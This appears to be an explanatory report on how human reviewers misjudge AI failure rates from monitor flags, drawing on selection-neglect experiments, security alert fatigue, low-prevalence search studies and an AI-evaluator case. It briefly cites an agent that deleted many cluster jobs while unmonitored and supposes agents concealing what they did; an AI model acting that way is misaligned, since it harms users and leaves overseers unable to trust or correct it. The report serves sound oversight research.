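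In *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022) gave each of 186 students in Valencia a virtual urn of 100 red and blue balls. The urn was equally likely to hold 10, 40 or 60 red balls. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls, putting each back before the next draw. It showed the student every red ball it drew, but showed each blue ball with 10% probability. The student then guessed how many red balls the urn held and rated their confidence.

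If red balls stand for failures, this is a monitor with a sensitivity of 100% and a false-positive rate of 10%. An urn with only 10 red balls would produce a display about 53% red on average. Someone who took it at face value would guess 60.

The three groups of 62 students differed only in what they knew about the selection. A third of the guesses should have been 60, and the average should have been about 36.7.

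| What students knew | Guesses of 60 | Average guess | Students who won the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact rule | 31.3% | 38.2 | 54.8% |
| That some draws were hidden, but not which | 53.1% | 46.0 | 46.8% |
| Nothing about hidden draws | 56.6% | 48.0 | 38.7% |

Students who knew the exact rule showed no selection neglect on average. Those who knew only that some draws were hidden guessed 60 about as often as those who knew nothing, and the small difference could easily be chance. The partly informed students' guesses also got worse with experience, rising from an average of 40.6 in the first round to 51.0 in the last as red balls accumulated on the screen.

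Confidence rose over the ten rounds in all three groups, and was no lower among students who didn't know the rule. Many of these students saw displays made up almost entirely of red balls, which should have made them suspicious because they knew that no urn was more than 60% red. Having taken university statistics courses made no systematic difference to the results.

These students couldn't have calculated the right answer without knowing the rule, but they could have expressed doubt, so their confidence is more revealing than their guesses. López-Pérez and colleagues show that even a careful reasoner can make this mistake. Someone who starts out unsure whether the computer is hiding balls can become convinced by a run of small samples that it isn't.

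### Does the objection survive?

The two experiments seem to conflict, since people who knew the exact rule neglected selection in Bonn but not in Valencia. López-Pérez and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Enke's task was harder. Their students only had to divide the number of red balls by the number of draws, while Enke's had to average several numbers and fill in the missing ones.

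*Everyday econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2023) reports results that fit this explanation. Participants in an investment game saw how earlier projects had turned out only if somebody had chosen to fund them, and the funded projects tended to be better than average. Participants were too optimistic about new projects, even though they had a full description of how the data arose. When that process was simpler, they neglected the selection less, but still substantially. So people probably need both a precise account of the filter and an easy calculation to correct for it.

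An overseer who knows only that the queue is filtered has about as much information as the middle group in Valencia. To know as much as the first group, she would need the monitor's sensitivity, which she can't learn from the queue. Even the first group had an easier problem than hers, because every red ball appeared on the screen and any missing ball had to be blue, while an unflagged session may or may not be a failure.

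The objection is right about overseers who have a trustworthy estimate of sensitivity from elsewhere. They only need to divide confirmed failures per output by that estimate, which is about as easy as the calculation in Valencia. They will probably get it right, provided they realise they need to do a calculation.

### Police captains and crime reports

Laboratory experiments with students can't settle whether professionals realise this, because the answer depends partly on experience. Barron and colleagues cite Koehler and Mercer, who found that both expert and novice investors took adverts for mutual funds at face value, although companies had advertised only their best performers. More direct evidence comes from Colombia, where citizens report only about 30% of crimes and police captains use the reports to decide where to send patrols.

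In *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions*, González, De Martini and colleagues (2025) tested 182 police captains with at least 12 years of service. For each of two fictitious neighbourhoods, the captains saw the number of crimes reported and the share of crimes that residents report. They earned money for picking the neighbourhood with more crime. If neighbourhood A has 120 reports and a reporting rate of 75%, it has 160 crimes. If neighbourhood B has 100 reports and a rate of 50%, it has 200, so B is the right answer even though A has more reports.

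When the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime, captains chose correctly 77% of the time. When the right choice required adjusting for reporting rates, they were correct only 41% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. About 30% never adjusted, 20% always did, and half sometimes did.

These captains could see the reporting rate, the equivalent of the monitor's sensitivity, which most AI overseers can't see. But in a part of the experiment where they could choose what to view at no cost, more than a third never opened the reporting rates. A later draft by the same team, *Mislearning from Selected Crime Data* (González, De Martini and colleagues, 2026), adds that captains whose last job involved analysing crime reports were more likely to look than those from administrative posts. Experience with selected data therefore seems to help, but it falls well short of solving the problem.

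Making the reporting rates more prominent didn't reduce captains' neglect of them. Advice from an algorithm that adjusted for the rates didn't help either, because the captains who most needed the advice tended to override it when it contradicted the raw counts. Captains who used an on-screen calculator didn't make this error, but they had probably already recognized that a calculation was needed.

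This makes it doubtful that a reminder would work as well on experienced overseers as it did on Enke's students. The comparison is imperfect, because Enke's hint prompted people to think about what was missing, while the captains were shown a number more prominently and may not have understood its relevance. A reminder about unflagged sessions takes almost no effort and is worth trying, but an organisation would be unwise to rely on it. It could instead have someone calculate the failure rate once, with its uncertainty, and base policy on that number rather than on reviewers' impressions.

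Both drafts are preliminary and the exact figures may change, but the main finding will probably hold because the gap between 77% and 41% is so large.

### When an unpatrolled area looks crime-free

In the examples so far, selection neglect has mostly made bad things look too common, but it can also make them look too rare. *Selection Neglect in Policing Decisions* (González, De Martini and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with a design and a theory but no results, sets out a simple model of how this happens.

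Suppose police can observe a crime only in an area they are patrolling. After *t* periods, they have patrolled an area *P* times and made *A* arrests. An officer who ignores selection treats a period without a patrol as a period without crime. The model uses a number λ (lambda) for the strength of the neglect, from 0 for none to 1 for complete neglect:

perceived patrols = *P* + λ × (*t* − *P*)

The officer begins with a prior estimate *c* of the chance of crime per period, and gives it as much weight as *w* periods of real observation. The updated estimate is

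estimated crime rate = (*w* × *c* + *A*) / (*w* + perceived patrols)

Take two areas that each have a crime in half of all periods, and an officer who starts with an estimate of 50% and a weight of 2. Over 20 periods, police patrol the first area every time and make 10 arrests. They patrol the second area four times and make two. For the first area, the estimate is 11/22, or 50%, whatever the value of λ. For the second, it depends on how much the officer neglects selection:

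| Strength of neglect (λ) | Perceived patrols | Estimated crime rate in the second area |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 21% |
| 1 | 20 | 14% |

The officer with complete neglect is also too sure of the answer, because the officer has counted 16 patrols that never took place. In the model, this makes patrolling the area to learn more seem less valuable, so police keep returning to the places where they made arrests before. A monitor retrained on its own flags could similarly keep flagging the kinds of cases it flagged before.

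The equivalent for AI oversight is a part of the organisation where no monitor runs. It produces no flags, which an overseer could easily mistake for a good record. Anthropic's agent that deleted a large number of cluster jobs was running unmonitored in such a place. An overseer could therefore both overestimate the failure rate where the monitor runs and underestimate it where it doesn't. She would also see less reason to audit the unmonitored traffic, even though she knows the least about it.

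The experiments with captains don't provide an estimate of λ for this situation, because their task involved neighbourhoods that reported different shares of crime, not areas where police saw nothing. People may find it easier to remember that an area had no patrols than to adjust for a reporting rate of 50%. If so, the model with complete neglect is too pessimistic.

### The clinician's illusion

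A similar problem in medicine is the "clinician's illusion", the impression among people who treat a disease that its typical course is longer and worse than it is. Clinicians see whoever is ill at the moment, so the probability that a case appears in their caseload is proportional to how long it lasts.

Suppose ten people a month come to a clinic with a new illness. Nine recover after one month and one stays ill for two years. After two years, the clinic will have nine short-term patients and 24 long-term ones at any given time. Long-term cases are 10% of everyone who falls ill but 73% of the clinic's current patients. *The clinician's illusion and the psychotherapy practice* (1994) models this process in psychotherapy, where most patients come for relatively few sessions but therapists spend most of their time with the minority who stay.

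Research samples can have the same bias. *Empirical evidence about recovery and mental health* examines a review of 50 studies of recovery from schizophrenia and finds that only four, with 434 of the 8,994 participants, recruited from the general population. According to *En attendant Godot*, early studies recruited mainly from hospital wards and specialist centres, where severe and chronic cases are concentrated, and later studies that followed patients from their first episode have found that better outcomes are achievable.

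Something similar could happen to people who review AI outputs, because real failures take longer to deal with than false alarms. Suppose a reviewer handles 500 flagged sessions a month at the precision of 8.3% used above. About 459 are false alarms that take two minutes each to dismiss, and 41 are failures that take four hours each to investigate. The failures take up about 91% of the reviewer's working time. A reviewer who estimated the failure rate from how the month felt would be even further from the true rate of 0.1% than one who counted cases.

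The comparison also has several limits. Nearly all of a clinician's patients have the disease, while most sessions in this queue are acceptable, so the reviewer may conclude that failures are rarer than they are. Severe illness tends to bring people to a doctor eventually, but a severe AI failure that looks like competent work may never reach the queue. And a monitor selects sessions by suspicion, not by duration, so the rule of proportionality doesn't apply to the queue itself.

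The most useful difference is that an overseer whose organisation logs its AI traffic can pull out unflagged sessions at any time, while a clinician can't easily find the people who recovered without treatment.

Despite its name, the medical argument shows only that a caseload is unrepresentative, not that clinicians fail to allow for this. A psychiatrist who knew how caseloads form could see mostly long-term patients and still give a sound prognosis. The evidence that people often don't make such allowances comes from experiments like Enke's.

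### Overseers of AI systems

No experiment seems to have measured selection neglect in people who oversee AI yet. The police study is the closest substitute, since it tested professionals on a task resembling their own work. But overseers probably have a harder task, because they have to estimate a single rate, usually without knowing the monitor's sensitivity, while the captains chose between two areas with known reporting rates. However, many overseers are engineers who work with classifiers every day, so they may be more alert to the issue than a police captain or a student.

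Enke's design would adapt well to testing whether reviewers neglect the sessions that a monitor doesn't flag. Researchers could run a monitor over a set of AI sessions whose true failure rate they had already established. One group of reviewers would read a batch of flagged sessions and estimate the failure rate for all sessions, along with a range they were fairly confident contained it. A control group would read the same batch along with a summary of the unflagged sessions, and the difference between the two groups' estimates would measure the neglect. A third group could get the batch with only a reminder that the unflagged sessions existed. The ranges would be as interesting as the estimates, because a reviewer who sees only flagged sessions ought to give a very wide range.

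## Alert fatigue: what many false alarms do to reviewers

Participants in the selection-neglect experiments each judged a handful of cases, but a professional reviewer of AI outputs may see hundreds of flagged cases a week, most of them false alarms. That volume can affect which cases the reviewer opens and how carefully she reads them. The best evidence of this comes from computer security, where people have reviewed machine-generated alerts for decades.

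A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Its software compares logged activity with detection rules and raises an alert when something matches. An analyst then decides whether the alert needs action.

In 2013 thieves stole credit card data from customers of the US retailer Target. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, recount that Target's new detection system had spotted the malware, and that a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. Those colleagues may have distrusted the system, had too many other alarms to read, or been worn out, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

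### The parts of alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the decline in how well people respond to alerts when they receive too many of them. The term covers all three explanations of what happened at Target:

| Part | What happens to the reviewer | Does it change what she believes? | What would relieve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | She has no time to read some cases properly | No | More reviewers or fewer alerts |
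| Learned distrust (the "cry wolf" effect) | She expects the next alarm to be false | Yes | More reliable alarms |
| Tiredness | She works more slowly and makes more mistakes | No | Rest |

Distrust changes the reviewer's belief about precision, and she may well be right. In the million-session example, about eleven of every twelve alarms are false. She goes wrong about the base rate only if she concludes that failures are rare among all outputs, which she can't learn from precision alone. Overload and tiredness make her miss failures she would otherwise have caught, without directly changing her beliefs. Distrust, overload and tiredness all lower the number of confirmed failures, so a manager who sees only that number could mistake the team's exhaustion for an improvement in the system's safety.

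The number of alerts alone can severely overload reviewers. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines the security operations centre (SOC) of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research computing centre in Illinois. The SOC's software handled 45% of alerts automatically, which left about 13,764 a day for a team of nine. If all nine spent eight hours a day only reading alerts, they would have about 19 seconds for each.

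### Why rare intrusions make most alarms false

Badly written rules cause some false alarms, but Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed that even a very good detector will raise mostly false alarms if intrusions are rare enough. He imagined a small computer installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day. An average intrusion leaves traces in ten records, so he treated the day's log as 100,000 events of ten records each. With two intrusions a day, the base rate is 2 in 100,000. The formula for precision then gives:

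| False-positive rate | False alarms per day | Precision if the detector catches every intrusion | Precision if it catches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |

As in the million-session example, precision depends far more on the false-positive rate than on sensitivity. Axelsson concluded that the false-positive rate is the limiting factor in a detector's usefulness.

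The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but Axelsson's conclusion also depends on how people behave. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, a security officer would get 102 alarms a day and would catch both intrusions by reading them all. Axelsson believed that the officer would soon learn to ignore every alarm because so few were real, even when there were few enough to investigate. Nobody had tested this in intrusion detection, so he relied on studies of settings such as power stations, mills and ships. They suggested to him that most operators would have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings were false.

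### What analysts count as a false alarm

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 SOC staff about their alarms and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs, mostly in the UK. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives. The 99% in the paper's title comes from one interviewee, who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". Survey answers varied more, with one respondent putting real threats at one in 100 of the alerts investigated and another at 50 in 200. These estimates come from a small group recruited through professional contacts, so they don't establish a typical rate.

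According to the interviews, most of the alarms behind the 99% figure were benign triggers, alerts that correctly match their rule but have a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule that looks for outdated versions of Java fires constantly at a company that knowingly runs old software. Other alarms were mistakes. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table", which is also a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an alarm.

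This distinction may explain why SOC staff interviewed for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) did not consider false positives a major problem. An analyst who doesn't count benign triggers will report far fewer false positives.

Yang and colleagues measured how much the definition matters. They sorted 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 into four groups: successful attacks, failed attacks, benign triggers, and alerts whose cause they couldn't determine. The same alerts give very different values for precision:

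| What counts as a true alarm | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Alerts from successful attacks | 0.01% |
| Alerts from successful or failed attacks | 27.4% |
| Those alerts plus benign triggers | 76.3% |

Someone could therefore report that 99.99% of these alerts were false, or that at most 24% were. Under the definition of failure used here for AI outputs, a benign trigger is a false alarm because a fully informed reviewer would find the activity acceptable. For example, an agent might delete files because its user asked it to. But a monitor that flags the deletion may be working exactly as designed, and a better detector of deletions wouldn't prevent the false alarm.

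The 0.01% also depends on the unit of counting. It represents 1,114 alerts from only three attacks, one of which produced 1,101 of them. If that attack had set off only a few alerts, the share would have been about a hundred times smaller. The centre's alerts also missed attacks. Of 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, four set off no relevant network alert, and staff learned of them from users or other sources. The alerts' sensitivity was therefore at most 64% for the known attacks, and any undiscovered attack would lower it. The centre's network is unusually open, so its figures are a poor guide to other organisations.

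Analysts may also dismiss an alert correctly without knowing what caused it. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at a European SOC six cases based on real alarms from their workplace. The analysts made the right decision 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations gave the true cause. The six cases were chosen for variety, so these figures don't measure how accurate the analysts are in everyday work. Still, the gap suggests that the reasons analysts log for dismissing alerts are less reliable than the dismissals themselves, which is a problem for anyone who uses those reasons to count benign triggers.

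Industry surveys rarely settle what share of alerts are false. A Security Magazine article about a 2022 cloud security survey led with one-fifth false positives, far below 99%. Both figures could describe the same queue, because the sources don't share a definition of a false positive. Companies that sell alert-management tools commission many of these surveys, and they benefit if the problem looks serious. The academic studies are small, but they include details of who took part and what was counted.

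### Do people respond less to unreliable alarms?

Designers of safety systems usually set alarm thresholds low to avoid missing anything dangerous, so most alarms are false. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, frequent false alarms can reduce operators' trust, and operators with less trust respond more slowly and less often.

In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were genuine. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly half the alarms when half were genuine. The rest answered nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

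Even people who pay attention to an unreliable warning may gain little from it. In one experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, an early warning sound helped people detect road hazards about 0.4 seconds faster, even though errors in its timing made it only 80% reliable. In a second experiment, some warnings were false alarms, and the sounds didn't help people however reliable they were. The two experiments also differed in how common hazards were, so false alarms may not be the whole explanation.

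The experiment closest to the work of a security operations center (SOC) gives weaker support for the cry-wolf account. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) had two groups classify simulated alarms. For one group, 50% of the alarms were false, and for the other, 86% were. The group with more false alarms was slower and less precise, but its sensitivity was not significantly different.

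Some of the loss of precision comes simply from the larger share of false alarms in the second group. Suppose people in both groups accept 80% of real alarms and 30% of false ones. Their precision would be 73% in the first group and 30% in the second, although they are equally good at the task. Participants were also told to classify the alarms, so they had less opportunity to ignore them than a busy analyst does. *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, Layman and colleagues, 2019), an earlier report on this research, even suggests that analysts grow comfortable with many false alarms and learn from them what normal activity looks like.

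### When ignoring alarms is rational

Investigating an alarm is worthwhile if the chance that it is real, multiplied by the loss that a response would prevent, outweighs the reviewer's time. At a precision of 8.3%, a reviewer opens about 12 sessions for every failure she finds. If each session takes ten minutes, finding one failure takes two hours. That is worthwhile if the failure is a deleted database that someone can still restore, but probably not if it is a clumsy summary. So a reviewer can rationally ignore a whole class of alarms if she knows roughly how precise they are and how bad the failures would be.

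Matching is harder to defend. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* gives the example of two buttons, one of which wins 70% of the time and the other 30%. Someone who presses them in those proportions wins 58% of the time, while someone who always presses the better one wins 70%. Similarly, if all alarms look alike and there is time to read them, investigating is worthwhile either for all of them or for none. A reviewer who opened 8.3% of the alarms at random would find only about 8.3% of the flagged failures. Opening only some alarms makes more sense when time is short, when some look more suspicious than others, or when the reviewer wants to check whether the alarms' precision has changed.

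A choice that is rational for a reviewer may also be bad for her employer. Alahmadi and colleagues note that some SOCs judge analysts by how many cases they close, which rewards quick dismissals. Analysts at outside contractors, by contrast, said they pass doubtful alarms on to the customer because they fear fines or looking incompetent. An organisation's recorded failure count may therefore be too low or too high, depending on which mistake its reviewers get blamed for.

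Dismissing alarms does more damage if reviewers log the unread ones as harmless. Suppose 10,890 flagged sessions arrive every month, and 900 of them are failures. Reviewers read every session in the first month. After that, they open a random share equal to the share logged as failures the month before, and mark the rest as harmless.

| Month | Sessions opened | Failures confirmed | Precision according to the log |
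|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,890 | 900 | 8.3% |
| 2 | 900 | 74 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 74 | 6 | 0.06% |
| 4 | 6 | 0 or 1 | about 0.005% |

The system fails just as often in the fourth month as in the first, but from the log, failures seem to have almost disappeared. Real reviewers wouldn't behave so mechanically, and anyone who opened 900 sessions and found 74 failures would know that about one in 12 flags was real. But a new manager, or an engineer who retrains the monitor on these labels, might see only the log. Recording unread cases as "not reviewed" fixes this. Precision in the second month would then be 74 out of 900, or 8.2%, very close to the true 8.3% because reviewers chose the sessions at random.

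### False alarms from AI evaluators

MagicSchool AI, which makes AI tools for schools, had a similar problem with automated monitors of its products. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes 21 evaluators, each a language model with a rubric for one type of failure, such as a factual error or excessive praise. The evaluators check outputs after the fact and flag failures for analysts, who look for ways to improve the product. Separate software moderates students' conversations in real time.

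Over six months the company ran 2.5 million evaluations, which produced about 140,000 failures. When a second model re-examined those failures, it did not confirm 94% of them. Most of the failure verdicts therefore depended on which model gave them, though some of the 94% may have been real failures, because the second model could also be wrong. In one incident, a supplier's upgrade to the model behind the factual-accuracy evaluator cut the pass rate from 97% to 11% in a single day, and staff had to spend time confirming that the products hadn't suddenly got worse.

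The team made three changes:

1. Most evaluators now judge a case up to three, four or five times, and flag it only if every run returns a failure. Cases on which the runs disagree go into a lower-priority record.
2. The team chose the model for each evaluator separately.
3. It softened most of the rubrics, for example by telling the model to pass a response if the violation was a matter of judgement.

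To measure the effect, the team ran the old and new evaluators on the same 2,482 synthetic test cases.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that were real failures | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Cases with at least one flag | 2,086 | 72 |

About one in two flags in the new queue marks a real failure, compared with one in 167 before. That helps a small team a great deal. But the share of cases with a flag fell from 84% to 2.9% without any change in the AI's responses, so anyone who used flags to measure quality would have wrongly concluded that the AI had improved enormously.

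The rise in real failures from 24 to 43 is less certain than the rise in precision. Staff checked the earlier flags partly with fixed rules and the later ones entirely by hand. If the rules had wrongly dismissed 100 real failures, the earlier precision would still have been only 3.1%, but the number of real failures flagged would have fallen from 124 to 43. The team also used these test cases to choose the new settings, so the evaluators may do worse on new material.

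To check for missed failures, the team wrote 570 examples of severe failure, and the new evaluators caught all of them. The check also led the team to reject one candidate rubric, which had passed a response that ignored a student's distress. But some evaluators had as few as 12 examples, and an evaluator that catches all 12 could still have a true sensitivity of about 74%. The team had also removed borderline cases from the set, so the result doesn't show whether the evaluators catch subtle failures.

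Subtle failures are also the ones that a unanimous panel is most likely to drop. If the runs were independent, the chance of flagging a failure would be:

| Chance that one run flags it | Three runs, all must agree | Five runs, all must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 95% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 3% |

In practice, repeated runs of one model tend to make the same mistakes. On three of the most important evaluators, going from one run to three cut flags by only about 40%. The panels therefore probably miss fewer subtle failures than the table implies, but also remove fewer false alarms. Rohlfs and colleagues think the rubric changes account for most of the reduction in false alarms.

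Those changes partly redefined failure. Under the old rubric for excessive praise, a response failed if it had three or more superlatives in a short span. Under the new one, it fails only if it has at least five and the praise crowds out the teaching. A response that failed under the old rubric may now pass, so the two sets of counts don't measure quite the same thing.

### What each remedy can hide

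Raising a monitor's threshold makes it miss more failures, but reviewers with limited time may still find more. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers sensitivity from 90% to 70% in the million-session example, and the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1%. The monitor would flag 1,699 sessions instead of 10,890, and precision would rise from 8.3% to 41%. A team with time for 500 randomly chosen flags would confirm about 206 failures instead of 41. A team that could read the whole queue would confirm 700 instead of 900. The stricter threshold is better for the overloaded team, unless the 200 extra missed failures are unusually serious. For both teams, the confirmed count changes although the true failure rate doesn't, so the organisation should run the old and new settings on some of the same outputs before comparing counts from before and after the change.

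An organisation can also tell a monitor to ignore a particular source of false alarms, such as a scheduled security scan. Each exception may be sensible when someone adds it, but people rarely remove it later. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, examined nine years of changes to a large public collection of security rules. Contributors added exceptions 5.4 times as often as they withdrew them, and an estimated 86.7% were still in force after three years. Exceptions lasted about as long even when the rule was the only one in the collection for a given type of attack. A fall in alerts over several years may therefore be partly due to accumulated exceptions. Giving each exception an expiry date would at least make someone reconsider it.

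Merging duplicate alerts saves reading time but can discard evidence. At the supercomputing centre, the software combined repeated scans by one attacker into a single alert and left out the list of targets. Yang and colleagues could identify a target in only 52% of the alerts. They raised the number of known targets from about 18,000 to 69,000 by checking the connection logs, but the centre deletes those logs after two years. Merging also changes the failure count. If an AI agent makes the same mistake in 200 sessions, one merged alert is convenient for the engineer fixing it, but the failure rate depends on all 200. A merged alert should keep the number of cases and a link to each.

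Ranking puts the most suspicious cases first, which makes good use of limited time if the ranking is accurate. But a failure that the monitor scores too low may never be reviewed, and the reviewed cases don't represent the rest of the queue. Suppose ranking puts 300 of the 900 failures among the first 500 of the 10,890 flagged sessions. Reviewers who applied that 60% rate to the whole queue would estimate 6,534 failures. If they instead assumed that every unread session was harmless, they would count only 300. Reading a small random sample of the lower-ranked sessions would expose both mistakes.

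## Rare failures: how their frequency changes what reviewers notice and count

Reading a random sample of low-ranked or unflagged sessions helps only if reviewers recognise the failures in it. Failures are much rarer there than among the sessions a monitor ranks highest, and psychologists have found that rarity alone changes people's judgement, even when they have plenty of time and no reason to distrust an alarm. Depending on the circumstances, people miss more of the clear cases or start counting borderline cases they used to let pass.

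### Telling cases apart and drawing the line

Signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions based on uncertain evidence, separates two influences on a reviewer's error rates. Discrimination is how well she can tell failures from acceptable outputs, and the decision criterion is how much evidence she needs before she calls an output a failure.

In the simplest version of the model, each session gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that it failed. For acceptable sessions, the evidence follows a bell curve centred on 0. For failures, it follows a bell curve of the same width centred on a higher value, *d*′ ("d-prime"), which measures discrimination in standard deviations. She calls a session a failure when the evidence exceeds her criterion, *k*. Writing Φ(*x*) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*,

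share of failures she catches = Φ(*d*′ − *k*)

share of acceptable sessions she wrongly calls failures = Φ(−*k*)

Raising *k* reduces false alarms but makes her miss more failures. She can improve on both only if *d*′ increases.

The best place for the criterion depends on how common failures are. A reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, and minds both kinds equally, should set

*k* = *d*′/2 + ln(acceptable sessions per failure) / *d*′

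Here is what that rule implies for a reviewer with a *d*′ of 2, in a practice set and in the two parts of the million-session example:

| Sessions she reads | Share that are failures | Failures she catches | Acceptable sessions she wrongly calls failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice set | 50% | 84% | 16% |
| Flagged queue | 8.3% | 42% | 1.4% |
| Unflagged sessions | 0.01% | 0.02% | almost none |

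She is equally good at telling cases apart in all three rows. But among unflagged sessions, she would make the fewest mistakes by accepting nearly everything. That would make an audit pointless, so she needs to treat a missed failure as much worse than a false alarm. To use the same criterion for unflagged sessions as for the queue, she would have to give missed failures about 890 times as much weight.

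### Rare targets are easier to miss

People don't follow this formula exactly, but they miss more targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

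In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) later tested experts at work by slipping 100 old mammograms into the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. Half showed cancer. The planted cases raised the share of scans with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported noticing them. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 scans in a laboratory session of about three hours.

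| | Clinic, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy scans called abnormal | 20% | 27% |

The 15 cancers that the clinic had missed were visible, since all six laboratory readers found seven of them and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

The rise in missed cancers is too large to put down to chance, but the fall in false positives could be chance. Under the model, a shift in the criterion alone would have lowered false positives to about 10%. Applying the model to the reported rates gives a *d*′ of about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic, which suggests that discrimination got worse too. That drop could easily be noise, since the clinic figures come from 50 cancers and 50 healthy scans, each read once. An earlier laboratory study by Gur and colleagues found no effect of prevalence on how well radiologists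 told cases apart.

The clinic and the laboratory also differed in the consequences of calling a scan abnormal. A radiologist in the laboratory can do so without sending a worried patient for more tests, which might lower her criterion for doing so whatever the prevalence of cancer. Evans and colleagues reply that people should, if anything, try harder with real patients, and that the errors follow the pattern found in other prevalence experiments. Their second point is more convincing, because care with real patients includes not alarming them needlessly. Rarity probably accounts for a good part of the difference, but the study can't show how much.

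People miss rare targets because they give up searching sooner, as well as because they adopt a higher criterion. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of baggage screening, reports that searchers look directly at fewer objects when targets are rare. Their attention may also drift. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. Both problems would matter for someone reading long AI transcripts. A reviewer who stops halfway through can't find a failure in the second half, however little evidence she would have needed.

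People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare. In a mobile phone game in which players screen luggage, 30 of the 78 illegal items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted these items only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Reviewers could therefore still miss some kinds of failure in a queue where 8.3% of sessions are failures. If ten of the 900 flagged failures involved an agent concealing what it had done, that kind would make up only 0.09% of the queue, and reviewers used to finding deleted files might overlook it.

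### When clear cases disappear, the definition widens

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the other group, that share began at 50% and fell in steps, reaching 6% after the first 350 dots.

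The first group judged the colours the same way at the end as at the beginning. The second group began calling some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Their judgements changed for dots in the middle of the range but barely changed for the clearest colours. This is called prevalence-induced concept change, in which people count more borderline cases as examples of something as clear examples become rarer.

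Levari and colleagues then tried to stop the effect. They told some students that blue dots would become less common. They asked others to judge the same colour the same way each time, and offered some of those a $10 bonus for being among the five most consistent. The effect persisted each time, and also when blue dots suddenly became rare. It reversed when they became more common.

The last of the seven experiments is the most relevant to AI oversight because participants had to read and judge text. Eighty-four students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. Other people had already rated the proposals as ethical, ambiguous or unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give participants a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching. When the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, students rejected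 more of the ambiguous ones.

Reviewers might similarly start counting smaller problems as failures as an AI system improves. Once agents stop deleting databases, for example, a reviewer may start to see a needlessly long answer as a failure. This can be reasonable, since an organisation may want higher standards for a better system. But if the standard rises without anyone deciding to raise it, this year's failure rate no longer measures the same thing as last year's.

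All seven experiments used Harvard students, so it's unclear how far the result generalises. FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a listing on a site that organises repeat studies, calls the phenomenon robust but asks for collaborators to test it again with new data. Other researchers have reproduced the colour result, though only under certain conditions.

### Which way will a reviewer drift?

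The low-prevalence effect raises the criterion and concept change lowers it. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that the direction of the shift depends largely on whether people learn if their answers were right. They repeated the dot task online and analysed data from 51 people, each of whom did it once with feedback after every answer and once without. The share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% partway through. After the drop, people called fewer dots blue when they got feedback and more when they didn't. Their ability to tell blue dots from the others hardly changed.

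Lyu and colleagues suggest that people with and without feedback keep track of different things. Someone without feedback notices that she is saying "blue" less often, suspects she has become too demanding, and compensates by saying it more readily. Someone with feedback notices that most of her errors are now false alarms, because most dots are no longer blue, and becomes more cautious about saying "blue".

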